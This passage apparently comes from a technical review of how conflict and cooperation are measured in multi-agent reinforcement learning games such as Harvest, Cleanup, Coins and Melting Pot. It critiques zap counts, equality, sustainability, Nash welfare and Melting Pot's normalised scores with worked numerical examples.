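An agent that would otherwise pick 50 apples, evenly spread over 1,000 steps, loses a little over one apple to a 25-step time-out and two or three to a 50-step time-out. The fine in the 2018 games is as large as its whole harvest. A move to a random location adds a walk, or saves one if the agent lands near more apples. In a game with Territory's rule, the loss would depend on timing, from nine tenths of the episode for a player removed at step 100 to one tenth for a player removed at step 900.

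The maximum number of tags also varies. Tagged players don't return in Territory, so the nine-player version can't have more than nine tags in an episode, even if the players fight until one or none is left. Twelve agents in the commons game could exceed that in a minor conflict. Territory players can also use the beam to destroy walls, so some of their shots aren't aimed at players.

Peace was designed for a game with time-outs, which the 2018 versions of Harvest and Cleanup don't have. In those versions, P would always be 5, the number of players, however often they fined one another. Hughes and colleagues left the score out and used P for the amount of waste that agents clean from the water, so a reader comparing their paper with the one that defined Peace could easily confuse the two meanings.

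Their fines do affect the return. Apples and fines are the only sources of reward in those games, and each successful fine lowers the group's total by 51. The number of fines is therefore the number of apples eaten minus the total return, divided by 51. If a group eats 1,000 apples and has a total return of 490, its members have fined each other ten times.

In Allelopathic Harvest, a first hit freezes its target for 25 steps without removing it from the map. A score based on removals would leave out those steps, even though the frozen player can't pick berries during them.

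Zap counts are most misleading as a measure of conflict in the Melting Pot games whose names end in "in the Matrix". Players collect tokens that stand for strategies, such as cooperating and defecting. When one player zaps another, the two play a matrix game with the strategies they have collected, and both receive the resulting payoffs. Players therefore earn reward by zapping, even if they cooperate every time.

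In the repeated two-player versions, both players leave the map for 5 steps after each interaction, and trained agents usually interact more than 50 times in an episode. Fifty interactions keep the players off the map for a total of 500 agent-steps, which over 1,000 steps gives a Peace score of 1.5, the same as the sharpshooter's, even if neither player ever defects. Agapiou and colleagues note that less trained agents take longer to interact, so a zap count in these games partly measures competence.

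Raw counts are therefore comparable only between runs of the same game with the same beam, number of players and episode length. Comparing different games would require converting each attack into the reward its victim loses.

### Zap totals

A total can be hard to interpret even within a single game. Xu and colleagues report total zap actions over trajectories of 500 steps. In CleanUp, the total fell during training under every algorithm they tried, then settled between 50 and 100, or one zap across the group every five to ten steps. In Harvest, it approached zero for all but two of the algorithms.

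These agents had no selfish reason to attack, because all the algorithms trained the group on a common objective, either the sum of everyone's rewards or a version that gives extra weight to whoever earns least. The remaining zaps in CleanUp may be random actions that did too little damage for the agents to unlearn them, or the agents may have found a use for moving each other around. The total number of zaps would be the same either way. The beam does the same thing in both games, so it can't explain the difference between them.

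Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) also report total zapping in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. They trained some agents to predict which behaviour their group punishes and rewarded them for zapping in line with those predictions. Groups of these agents zapped about as often as groups of ordinary agents in Allelopathic Harvest, and more often in a variant of Clean Up. Their collective return was higher in both games.

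Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the improvement must come from how the agents use zaps, since the number of zaps didn't fall. In both games, an agent may zap a neighbour to get at its food or to punish it for breaking a rule, and a total count of zaps includes both. The commons game presents a similar puzzle, since Peace fell while the group's return rose.

The same paper records data that could be used to calculate a better rate. It defines a sanctioning opportunity as a moment when one agent is in range to zap another, and records whether it does. If two groups each zap 60 times, but one has 600 opportunities and the other has 6,000, the second group is much more restrained because it attacks in 1% of its opportunities rather than 10%. Dividing zaps by opportunities would account for how often agents meet, which dividing by time does not. This matters because a crowded map can produce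 more encounters per step than an empty one. Vinitsky and colleagues use these records to train their agents, not to score conflict.

### Harm without a shot

In Coins, players can hurt each other badly without a beam, because taking a coin in the other player's colour deducts 2 points from that player. Suppose 100 coins appear, half in each colour, and each gives 1 point to whoever takes it. If both players take only their own colour, each ends with 50 points. If both take whichever coin is nearest and collect 50 each, about 25 of the coins each player takes will be in the other's colour. Each player then gains 50 points from the coins it takes and loses about 50 from the coins the other takes, for a return of about zero.

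Agapiou and colleagues describe the same pattern, with returns around zero when both players defect and large positive returns when both cooperate. None of the agents they trained learned to cooperate. Nobody leaves play in this example, so Peace would be at its maximum of 2 in both cases, and beam use would be zero, but collective return would fall from 100 to 0.

One could count wrong-colour coins instead, and some of Melting Pot's background players do something like this. The harsh ones retaliate after their partner takes one wrong-colour coin, while the more generous ones wait until the partner has taken three within 150 steps. This is a sensible way to count attacks in Coins, but someone who knew the game had to decide which act counted as an attack.

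In Territory, players can take each other's reward by painting over walls. A painted wall gives its owner 0.01 reward per step on average, so if a player paints over ten of a neighbour's walls and holds them for 500 steps, the neighbour loses about 50. Agapiou and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which a player flings paint through a wall to claim the side facing its neighbour. They call this "somewhat aggressive", though less so than zapping, and a zap count does not include it.

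Taking the last apple in a patch is harder to classify because it looks the same as any other harvest. But it destroys the patch for the rest of the episode, which may harm the other players far more than a 25-step time-out.

A threat can also do harm even if no one carries it out. Some Melting Pot maps have rooms full of apples with a single entrance that one player can defend. If the others have learned from earlier episodes to stay away, the defender may never need to fire. The log would then show perfect peace, even though one player has a room of apples and the threat of being hit keeps the others out.

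### Harm compared with what?

All these cases suggest measuring the harm itself. Philosophers usually assess harm by comparing what happened to the victim with what would have happened if the other agent had acted differently. Two works from 2022 define this idea formally, using different points of comparison.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens et al., 2022) measures harm by comparing an action with a default action. The harm is how much better off the victim would have been under the default, or zero if it would have been no better off. Suppose the default is not to fire, and agent A tags agent B. If B ends the episode with 40 apples but would have had 44 if A had not fired, A has done 4 apples' worth of harm.

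Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead use a default utility, a level of welfare below which an outcome can count as harmful. Their yes-or-no definition of harm needs a causal model, which specifies how each event depends on others, and a utility for every outcome. Richens and colleagues explain that in the simplest cases the definition reduces to two conditions: the victim ends up below the default utility, and another action available to the agent would have left the victim better off.

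A has harmed B if the default is 50 apples, but not if it is 30, even though the tag left B with four fewer apples in both cases.

The choice of default matters even more for free-riding. Suppose A stays in the orchard in Cleanup and B ends with 10 apples, but would have had 30 if A had helped clean. If the default is to stay in the orchard, A has failed to benefit B but has not harmed it. If the default is to do a fair share of the cleaning, A has harmed B by 20 apples. Data from the game cannot settle which default is right, because that depends on what the players owe each other.

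Simple comparisons also fail when several agents are ready to do the same thing. Suppose A takes the last apple in a patch, and C would have taken it one step later. The patch would have died even if A had held back, so A appears to have done almost no harm. C never touched the apple and did no harm either, so the loss of the patch is attributed to nobody.

With a causal model, one can avoid this problem by holding fixed the fact that C did not take the apple and changing only what A did. The patch then survives, so A's act counts as a cause of the loss.

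Such definitions are unusually easy to apply in grid worlds because researchers can rerun events, which they can't do with a real war or lawsuit. A researcher can save the state of the game just before a shot, replace the shot with the default action, and run the rest of the episode again with the same random numbers controlling the apples. The harm is the difference in the target's return between the two runs. Averaging out chance would take many reruns, and the researcher would have to decide whether to follow the consequences for 25 steps or to the end of the episode. Following them to the end would include any retaliation.

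None of the studies of Gathering, the commons game, the 2018 games or Melting Pot uses either definition, nor do the studies that produced the two sets of zap totals. They report shots, time-outs and returns. Other studies may have used one of the definitions, since this takes only a simulator and a choice of default.

The closest measure of harm to others in Melting Pot is the average return of the background players, which Agapiou and colleagues propose as a secondary score. If it drops when the agents under test join the game, those agents may be harming the others with a beam, with paint or by eating too much. This score would capture nearly all the harm that a zap count misses.

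Measuring harm by the drop in other players' returns still needs a default, because the result depends on who would have been there instead. Suppose five background players average 60 apples each by themselves, 48 when two more background players join, and 45 when two newcomers join instead. The five lose an average of 15 apples each when the newcomers join, but they would lose 12 with two extra background players, so only 3 of the 15 are due to how the newcomers behave.

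## Unequal shares and depleted stocks: equality and sustainability

Neither collective return nor a count of attacks shows who ate the apples or when. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced two more scores: equality (E), which measures how evenly the agents share the reward, and sustainability (S), which measures how late in the episode they collect it. A low E could be read as a symptom of conflict over who gets the resource, and a low S as a symptom of conflict over how fast the group uses it.

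Perolat and colleagues use "conflict" to mean tagging and treat inequality and depletion as separate outcomes. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* lists over-harvesting and "open conflict" as separate ways for a group to do badly. None of the studies of these games discussed here defines conflict by unequal shares, though other authors may. Hammond and colleagues come closest, since they count the exhaustion of a shared resource as conflict. But they do so because everyone could have done better, which neither E nor S measures directly.

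### How evenly the agents share

The best argument for E is that it can reveal domination that the other measures miss. When one agent keeps the others out of a room of apples by threat alone, collective return may be high and there are no shots to count, but that agent's return is far above everyone else's.

Unequal shares can also lead to attacks. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents whose objectives depended partly on how the other agents were doing. Some had objectives that penalised inequality and could see each other's rewards. In a version of Commons Harvest where a beam hit costs the target 50, groups of these agents ended with an average collective return of −1,935. Results varied widely between training runs, but only the beam could have produced such a loss. Inequality gives agents that are penalised for being behind a reason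 to shoot, which purely selfish agents lack because their neighbours' returns don't enter their objectives.

The formula is

E = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j|) / (2N × Σ_i R_i)

The fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If four agents have returns of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the six pairs differ by 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, or 100 in total. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 200. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 100 = 800, so the Gini coefficient is 0.25 and E is 0.75.

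If all agents have the same positive return, E is 1. If one agent takes everything, E is 1/N, which is 0.5 in a group of two and about 0.08 in a group of twelve. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* replaces N with N − 1 in the denominator, so that E is always 0 when one agent takes everything. The difference is large in small groups. Returns of 15 and 2 give an E of 0.62 with the original formula and 0.24 with the modified one.

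E depends only on proportions, so (10, 10), (9, 9) and (1, 1) all score a perfect 1. Falling from (10, 10) to (9, 9) is clearly an avoidable welfare loss, but E stays at 1. E does drop for (15, 2), which may involve no avoidable loss. In the same study's two-player Harvest experiment, selfish agents had the highest equality, 0.99, although they left hardly any apples on the map. The study's own method had an equality of 0.96 and a collective return almost 50% higher.

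E is only slightly better at tracking harm. In the earlier example of two players on one patch, A's shot leaves A with 5 apples and B with none, so E is 0.5, the lowest possible value for two players. But if two agents tag each other equally often, their returns may stay equal and E remains at 1. E also falls when one agent finds apples faster than the others without attacking anyone.

So E does not generally track either definition of conflict, except in a group whose members themselves dislike inequality. Suppose each agent's satisfaction is its return minus half of any lead it has over the other. In (15, 2), the agent with 15 then has a satisfaction of only 8.5. Both agents therefore prefer (10, 10), and the unequal outcome is an avoidable loss by their own standards.

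### When returns are negative

The formula for E works properly only if no agent ends the episode with a negative return, but fines and cleaning penalties can easily push a return below zero. Suppose two agents have returns of 10 and −9. The difference of 19 counts twice, making 38, and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, so E is −8.5. If each agent eats one more apple, the returns are 11 and −8, the denominator is 12, and E is about −2.2. E rises by more than six even though the gap between the agents is still 19.

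When the total is negative, the fraction changes sign and any inequality raises E above 1, the value for perfect equality. For example, returns of −1 and −3 give 1.25. When the total is zero, E is undefined.

If no agent has a negative return, the original formula gives an E of at least 1/N, so a lower value with a positive total return proves that at least one agent ended with a loss. But E can look ordinary even when an agent has a large loss. In one condition of *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, ten agents in Cleanup had an average equality of 0.55 while the worst-off agent's return averaged −211. The study also reports a collapse in which every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality in that case was 1.00, even though the agents lost about 287 each.

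Adding a constant to every return removes the negative numbers, but the constant then largely determines the value of E. For example, adding 100 to returns of 10 and −9 gives 110 and 91, so E is 0.95, which is close to perfect equality.

### Taking turns

E uses the returns from a single episode, so it can't distinguish a group whose members take turns at a penalized job from one in which the same agents always do it. Mohamed and colleagues study this problem in a game called Escape Room. In the five-agent version, a door opens if at least three agents pull a lever at the same step. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and every agent standing at the open door gets 10. The best episode therefore gives two agents 10 each and three agents −1 each, for a total of 17.

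The equality of that episode is only 0.22. This is an accurate description if the same three agents pull the lever every time. If the five agents take turns pulling it, each averages 3.4 per episode and their long-run returns are perfectly equal, but every episode still scores 0.22.

The solution is to average each agent's return over many episodes before comparing agents. This works only if agents keep their identities from one episode to the next and the episodes come from the same training run. If a different agent becomes the permanent winner in each run, averaging across runs would hide the inequality within each run.

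From these averages, Mohamed and colleagues calculate the collective return, the lowest return of any agent, and the Nash welfare, which is a geometric mean:

Nash welfare = exp[(1/N) × Σ_i log(1 + max(R̄_i + c, 0))] − 1

Here R̄_i is agent i's average return. The constant c is 5 in Escape Room, where returns can be negative, and 0 in the other games. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm finite for an agent with zero return.

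For a given total, Nash welfare is highest when everyone has the same return. In Escape Room, it is 6.96 with fixed roles and would be 8.4 with perfect rotation, which would also raise the lowest return from −1 to 3.4. Because of the constant, a group that never touches the lever has a Nash welfare of 5, so these values mean little without that baseline.

In the experiments, every group that learned to escape left the same agents at the lever each time, until Mohamed and colleagues gave the agents a memory of past episodes. Each agent kept a running average of its estimates of everyone's returns, and its own gains counted for less if it had been ahead. With this memory, one kind of agent shared the lever in all eight training runs. Its lowest return rose to 1.27 and its Nash welfare to 7.50, but its collective return fell from 17 to about 13. The agents shared the job without coordinating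 their turns. Exactly three of them pulled the lever at the first step in 18% of episodes, the rate expected if each agent chose independently.

In the grid worlds, these measures change the ranking of the groups. "Benevolent" agents in this table gain when the others' average outcome rises. Some agents see the actual rewards of other agents, while others estimate those rewards by calculating what they would have earned in the other agent's place.

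| Game and agents | Collective return | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: selfish | 248 | 5.4 | 37.0 |
| Clean Up: benevolent, see rewards | 1,530 | 0.0 | 70.4 |
| Clean Up: averse to inequality, estimate rewards | 1,353 | 251.5 | 269.9 |
| Commons Harvest: selfish | 211 | 27.9 | 30.1 |
| Commons Harvest: benevolent, see rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Commons Harvest: benevolent, estimate rewards | 416 | 8.5 | 35.9 |

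In Clean Up, the benevolent agents that saw each other's rewards collected the most, but two of the five did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got nothing throughout training. The inequality-averse agents collected 12% less, but none got far less than the others. In Commons Harvest, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples in the most productive group shown here, so that group's Nash welfare was lower than that of selfish agents that had depleted the stock.

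High Nash welfare doesn't prove that agents care about each other. In Commons Harvest, the highest value, 42.0, came from a control group in which Mohamed and colleagues only rescaled each agent's own reward and gave it no information about the others.

Nash welfare is closer than E to measuring avoidable loss, because it falls from 10 to 9 when a group's returns change from (10, 10) to (9, 9). Any change that helps some agents and hurts none will raise it, unless the agents who gain have returns so far below zero that the formula cuts them off. But like collective return, it can be low without any waste. It is 5.9 for (15, 2) and 9 for (9, 9), although only (9, 9) is worse for both agents than (10, 10).

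The lowest return is cruder, since it doesn't change if everyone except the poorest agent gains or loses. It can still be a good target for optimisation. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* used an AI coding agent to improve the instructions and tools with which a language model writes policies for Cleanup. When the target was the total, the policies written by Gemini 3.1 Pro earned a reward of 3.20 per step and the worst-off agent lost 211. When the target was the lowest return, they earned 3.16 per step and the worst-off agent gained 290. Most of the pipelines designed for the second target had agents take turns cleaning. Gemini's total barely fell, but the total for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had more trouble writing such schedules, fell by about 18%.

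Collective return, Nash welfare and the lowest return all belong to one family of objectives. Xu and colleagues train agents on this family, which sums x^(1−α)/(1−α) over the agents, where x is an agent's expected return and α sets the importance of fairness. At α = 0 this is the total return. At α = 1 the formula becomes the sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes in the same way as an unshifted geometric mean. As α grows without limit, only the lowest return matters. The outcome (30, 2) ranks above (10, 10) at α = 0 and α = 0.5, but below it at α = 1. In their experiments, a higher α usually led to a lower Gini coefficient, though training became unstable above 1 because so much depended on the weakest learner.

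### Sharing the work

Equal rewards don't imply equal work. If two agents in Cleanup eat 50 apples each but only one of them ever cleans, E is still 1. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* (July 2026) therefore reports a second score, M, which applies its equality formula to the number of steps each agent spends cleaning. M is 1 if the agents clean equally and 0 if one agent does all the cleaning.

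The study trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam fails half the time. M was 0.74 for the study's own method. It was 0.0 for standard learners, whether they trained on their own reward or on the average of both agents' rewards, because one agent always cleaned and the other never did. M differs most clearly from E for inequality-averse agents, which scored 0.60 for reward (E) but only 0.22 for work (M). According to the study, the free rider left some of the apples to its partner instead of helping to clean.

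Labour can't be negative, so M avoids the worst fault of E, though it is undefined if nobody cleans. A low M may mean exploitation or efficient specialisation, and M alone isn't enough to tell which. If the cleaner gets a generous share of the apples, both agents may prefer specialising to taking turns.

### How late the agents collect

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect positive reward:

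S = average over episodes of (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_N) / N

Here t_i is the mean time step at which agent i gets a positive reward. If an agent eats three apples at steps 100, 200 and 600, its t_i is 300. When agents strip the map of apples early, there are none left to collect later, so S is low.

The best argument for sustainability (S) as a metric is that it can give early warning of a collapse. In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, S fell steadily as the agents learned to harvest faster, while collective return was still near its peak. Collective return collapsed only later, when the agents had become fast enough to destroy the stock.

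But S measures when agents collect reward, not how much they collect. If an agent in an episode of T steps eats one apple every k steps, the average time of its apples is (T + k)/2. With T = 1,000, an apple every step gives 500.5, an apple every 10 steps gives 505, and an apple every 100 steps gives 550. A steady harvest scores about T/2 even when it is small, and smaller harvests score slightly higher.

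Delay also raises S. Suppose a group in Cleanup gets the first apples to grow at step 100 and then harvests steadily until the end of the episode. Its S is about 550. If the first apples grow at step 400 instead, S is about 700, even though the group has gone 300 more steps without a harvest.

S also gives each agent the same weight, regardless of how much it eats. If one agent eats 500 apples at an average step of 100 and another eats a single apple at step 900, S is 500. An agent that never eats has no t_i, so the programmer must decide whether to leave it out or assign it a value such as zero.

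Guo and colleagues measure the stock more directly, by counting the apples left on the map. Another option is time to depletion, the step at which no more apples can grow. At the worst point of training in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, this happened about 500 steps into the episode. Here is how the measures compare in four invented episodes of 1,000 steps.

| Group's behaviour | Apples eaten | S | Apples left at the end | Time to depletion |
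|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips the map in 200 steps | 200 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Harvests steadily | 600 | 500 | 60 | Never |
| Eats one apple every 50 steps | 20 | 525 | 100 | Never |
| Harvests steadily, then takes the rest in the last 50 steps | 660 | 543 | 0 | 1,000 |

All three measures identify the first group, which strips the map early. The third group scores higher than the second on S and on the number of apples left, although it hardly eats anything, and time to depletion doesn't distinguish the two. The fourth group does best, because the map resets after the episode and any apples left behind are wasted, but its final apple count is as bad as the first group's.

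Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their count of remaining apples stays high when agents collect nothing. Their overly restrained altruistic agents show a milder form of this problem. In the open version of Commons Harvest, these agents left about 38 apples and had a return of 255, while agents with fully shared reward left about 24 and had a return of 420.

Sustainability (S) is closer to measuring avoidable welfare loss than costly harm, but only in games where agents can destroy the supply. In those games, a low S is good evidence that the group could have had more apples, but a normal S doesn't show that the group did well. S doesn't track costly harm because an agent that overharvests usually gives up nothing to do it. S also doesn't measure who benefits. In Mohamed and colleagues' Commons Harvest experiments, both benevolent groups in the table above had an S of 195, although one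 agent took most of the apples in one group and the other group shared them far more evenly.

### A different count for each game

The number of apples left is one of several measures that Guo and colleagues chose to suit particular games.

| Game | What they count |
|---|---|
| Coins | Coins that match the collector's colour |
| Commons Harvest (three maps) | Apples left on the map |
| Clean Up | Water tiles cleaned |
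| Coop Mining | Gold mined, which requires cooperation |
| Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms eaten, which reward only the other agents |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens received from others |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Cooperative resources collected |

These counts are easy to interpret and avoid the odd behaviour of E and S, but they measure cooperation, and less cooperation doesn't always mean more conflict. In Coins, selfish agents collected about 101 coins in their own colour, compared with 164 for agents with shared reward. The gap in their returns was much larger, at 39 compared with 164. If the penalty for taking the other player's colour is 2, as in Melting Pot, the selfish agents must also have taken about 62 coins of the wrong colour, which did the harm but aren't included in the count.

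More of the cooperative behaviour isn't always better, either. In Clean Up, agents with fully shared reward cleaned about 110 tiles, slightly more than the 107 cleaned by agents with partly shared reward, but their return was far lower.

### Using the scores to diagnose a failure

Even if equality and sustainability don't measure conflict, they may help explain why a group is doing badly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a March 2026 study by Víctor Gallego, tests this with language models that write policies as computer programs. Each program takes the full game state and an agent's number, and returns that agent's next action. All ten agents run the same program.

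After each test, the language model receives its previous program and feedback, and writes an improved version. Sparse feedback includes only the average return per agent. Dense feedback adds U, E, S and Peace, with a short definition of each. In both cases, the model's instructions are to maximise the average return. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three rounds of improvement, five test episodes per program and three independent runs of each condition.

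In this version of Gathering, apples return after 25 steps and two hits remove an agent for 25 steps. In Cleanup, each use of the cleaning beam lowers the agent's reward by 1, and a separate penalty beam lowers its user's reward by 1 and its target's by 50. For comparison, the study includes a simple reinforcement learner (a Q-learner) and a fixed program that always walks to the nearest apple.

| Game and policy | Feedback | U | E | S |
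|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering: Claude | Sparse | 3.47 | 0.72 | 403 |
| Gathering: Claude | Dense | 3.53 | 0.84 | 453 |
| Gathering: Gemini | Sparse | 4.58 | 0.97 | 503 |
| Gathering: Gemini | Dense | 4.59 | 0.97 | 503 |
| Gathering: Q-learner | – | 0.77 | 0.83 | 508 |
| Cleanup: Claude | None (first attempt) | −1.01 | −3.06 | 137 |
| Cleanup: Claude | Sparse | 1.14 | −0.47 | 233 |
| Cleanup: Claude | Dense | 1.37 | 0.09 | 295 |
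| Cleanup: Gemini | Sparse | 1.79 | 0.13 | 386 |
| Cleanup: Gemini | Dense | 2.75 | 0.54 | 433 |
| Cleanup: Q-learner | – | −0.16 | 0.20 | 209 |
| Cleanup: nearest apple | – | 0.10 | 0.61 | 16 |

The Gathering results confirm that S barely distinguishes a large steady harvest from a small one. The best policy collected about six times as much as the Q-learner, 4.59 apples per step against 0.77, yet its sustainability was slightly lower, 503 against 508. Both values are close to half the episode length. The map has about 120 places where apples grow, which allows roughly 4.8 apples per step, so the best policy took nearly all the available apples and the Q-learner left most of them. Neither could have depleted the supply, because apples in Gathering always grow back.

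The average equality (E) of −3.06 in Cleanup comes from Claude's first attempts, before any feedback. E ranged from −15.9 to 1.00 across those tests, so a few extreme values could dominate the average. The negative average shows that some agents lost reward, but calling this group three or four times as unequal as another would be meaningless.

The reported values also don't fit the printed formula, which always gives 1 or more when the total is negative. The Q-learner's total in Cleanup was negative throughout its reported range, yet its equality averages 0.20. The code presumably handles negative totals differently, perhaps by ignoring the minus sign.

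Dense feedback raised Gemini's collective return in Cleanup by 54% and Claude's by 20%, but made almost no difference in Gathering. Gallego attributes this to what the study calls *feedback aliasing*, where different failures produce the same reward. In Cleanup, collective return first rises with the number of cleaners and then falls. Suppose four cleaners would be best, and a group earns 1,000, with an average return of 100, with either two cleaners or seven. A language model given only that average has no basis for choosing between adding and removing cleaners.

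According to the study, equality (E) and sustainability (S) distinguish having too few cleaners from having too many. With too few, the apples stop growing and S is low. With too many, E is low because the cleaners get much less reward than the agents who are eating. In Gathering, the agents' main task is to keep out of each other's way, and the collective return alone shows whether they are succeeding.

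The programs fit this explanation. With dense feedback, the language model wrote a Cleanup policy that assigned more cleaners as pollution increased. With sparse feedback, it wrote one in which only four of the ten agents could ever clean, each at a fixed pollution level. The nearest-apple program also supports the part about sustainability (S), since it never cleans and its S is only 16.

The part about E is weaker, because in the collapse that *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* reports, everyone cleaned and equality was perfect. Too much cleaning therefore lowers E only while some agents are still eating. Too few cleaners can also lower E, since the few who clean lose reward by firing the beam while the others don't.

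The experiment also doesn't show which score helped. The language models were given all four scores and their definitions together, and they may have found better strategies from the definitions alone. Each condition had three runs, and the results overlap considerably. Gemini's collective return in Cleanup ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with sparse feedback and from 1.44 to 3.49 with dense feedback. Showing the models one score at a time, or the definitions without the numbers, would test the explanation more directly.

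## Whether one score is enough

Suppose four agents share an apple field for 100 steps, and the most they could collect between them is 80 apples. These are four invented ways the episode might go:

- A, restraint: each agent picks 20 apples at a steady pace, and nobody fires.
- B, early depletion: the agents strip the field in a rush, at an average step of 10, and get 10 apples each.
- C, exclusion: one agent tags the others six times, putting its target out of play for 25 steps each time. It gets 48 apples and the others get 4 each.
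- D, a fine: the beam in this version takes away reward instead of removing its target. Each agent picks 20 apples, but one of them fires once, which costs it 1 and its target 50.

| Episode | Returns | Beam hits | U | E | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, restraint | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 50 | 4.0 |
| B, early depletion | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 10 | 4.0 |
| C, exclusion | 48, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 50 | 2.5 |
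| D, a fine | 19, −30, 20, 20 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.30 | 50 | 4.0 |

Episode A ranks first or ties for first on every score. Episode D is worst on collective return (U) and equality (E), B on sustainability (S), and C on peace (P).

If conflict means avoidable welfare loss, B and D are conflicts, because A would have been better for some agents and worse for none. C is harder to judge, because the agent with 48 apples would be worse off in A. If the group could also have reached 50, 10, 10 and 10, all four agents would have been better off, and C would be a conflict too. But if an even split is the only way to collect more than 60 apples, C involves no avoidable loss.

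If conflict means giving something up to hurt others, C and D are conflicts and B is not. The harm in C and D is about the same. Compared with A, the three victims in C lose 48 apples in total, and the target in D loses 50. Yet C has six times as many hits as D, and D has a perfect Peace score because nobody leaves play.

D's equality score also depends on how one treats its negative return. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) count negative returns as zero when they calculate equality in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, the paper that introduced Melting Pot. Doing the same here would raise D's score from −0.30 to 0.74 and make C the least equal episode.

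### The case for several scores

In single-agent reinforcement learning, expected return is the standard measure of how well the agent is doing. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can measure this for a group with mixed incentives, so they introduced four. Hughes and colleagues repeat the claim, and so does *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which gives inequality as an example of what a single number may not show.

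Perolat and colleagues' own experiment supports using more than one measure. During training, the agents went from wandering at random to routinely tagging one another. Comparing collective return only at the start and end would miss this change, because the final value was just slightly higher.

A high collective return can also result from a failure in training. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes training runs of Harvest in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Collective return in these runs was very high because the apple stock lasts longer with one fewer agent harvesting it. The paper's main results exclude these runs. This is sensible, but it required checking each agent's return before trusting the total.

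As an alternative, the same study multiplies collective return by equality. In the four episodes above, this gives 80 for A, 40 for B, 27 for C and about −9 for D. C ranks above B by collective return alone but below it by the product. The game doesn't determine which ranking is right, since C yields 20 more apples but B shares its apples evenly. The product also assumes that equality lies between 0 and 1, but in D it falls outside that range.

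A single score can account for distribution if one decides in advance how to weigh equality against the number of apples collected. But the score doesn't show how much of the result comes from each. If the number of apples is multiplied by a measure of equality, a score of 27 could come from 60 apples shared very unevenly or from 27 apples shared perfectly equally.

Using several scores has the opposite weakness, because they often don't give a full ranking. Episode A is at least as good as the others on all four scores, but among B, C and D, each episode beats each of the other two on at least one score, so a researcher can't pick the least bad of the three from the scores alone. Reporting more scores also gives a new algorithm more chances to come first on one of them by luck.

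### Melting Pot's single score

Melting Pot exists to rank algorithms. In 2021 Leibo and colleagues complained that multi-agent research had no accepted common test for comparing algorithms, unlike image recognition, where researchers had long competed on the same set of labelled pictures. They wanted a main score that was easy to interpret and worked in every game, including those with a fixed total reward and those without time-outs.

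They chose the *focal per-capita return*, the average return of the agents under test (the focal players). The background players affect this score only by changing the focal players' returns. In episode C, the score is 48 if the agent that fires is the only focal player, 4 if its three victims are the focal players, and 15 if all four are. In episode A, it is 20 in every case. Excluding others therefore scores more than twice as high as restraint when the only focal player excludes the background players.

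Melting Pot varies the mix of focal and background players. Focal players are the minority in *visitor* scenarios and the majority in *resident* scenarios. The 2021 version also had *universalization* scenarios, which test what happens when every player uses the same policy. An agent that gains by harming others should do badly when it plays with agents like itself. The average over many scenarios can therefore reflect harm to others even though it leaves out the victims' returns, as long as the harmful agents can't tell each other from background players.

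The mixing can lower the scores of populations that divide their work. Suppose a population trained for Clean Up has two agents that always clean and five that always eat. Agapiou and colleagues filled each focal place in their tests with an agent drawn at random from the population, and the same agent could fill several places. With four focal places, the chance of drawing no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. Such a group may get a low score even though relations between its members have not worsened. Leibo and colleagues penalise this kind of specialisation on purpose, because they want agents that can take up whatever role the situation needs.

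### Random players, exploiters and Coins

A return of 20 may be excellent in one game and poor in another, so the raw averages can't be combined across games. For each scenario, Agapiou and colleagues rescale them:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

An agent's score in a scenario is its return rescaled so that the worst agent tested there scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst should be a random agent, which ignores what it observes, and the best should be an *exploiter*, which trains for a billion steps in the test scenario itself. If the random agent's return is 5 and the exploiter's is 45, an agent with a return of 25 scores 0.5.

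This works only if the exploiter scores well. In several scenarios, including one each in Clean Up and the closed version of Commons Harvest, it did no better than the random agent. The top of the scale is then whatever the best ordinary agent achieved, so mediocre agents can get scores near 1. One cause, identified by Leibo and colleagues in 2021, is that an exploiter maximises its own reward, which is a poor way to find the best result in a game that calls for cooperation. They suggested that exploiters sharing reward with each other might give a better upper bound.

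A random agent's score can also be a poor choice for the bottom of the scale. In one Collaborative Cooking scenario, the random agent did better than every trained agent because the background players were competent cooks and it mostly kept out of their way.

A bad scale distorts scores most in Coins, where mutual defection gives returns around zero but the random agent gets a large negative return. Suppose the random agent gets −60, which is scored as 0, and the best agent tested gets 5, which is scored as 1. An ordinary agent that takes every coin in reach and gets a return of 0 then scores 60/65, or 0.92, which looks like near-mastery. If two cooperators could get 50 each and the top of the scale were 50, the same agent would score 0.55. Agapiou and colleagues noticed the problem only because they watched the agents play.

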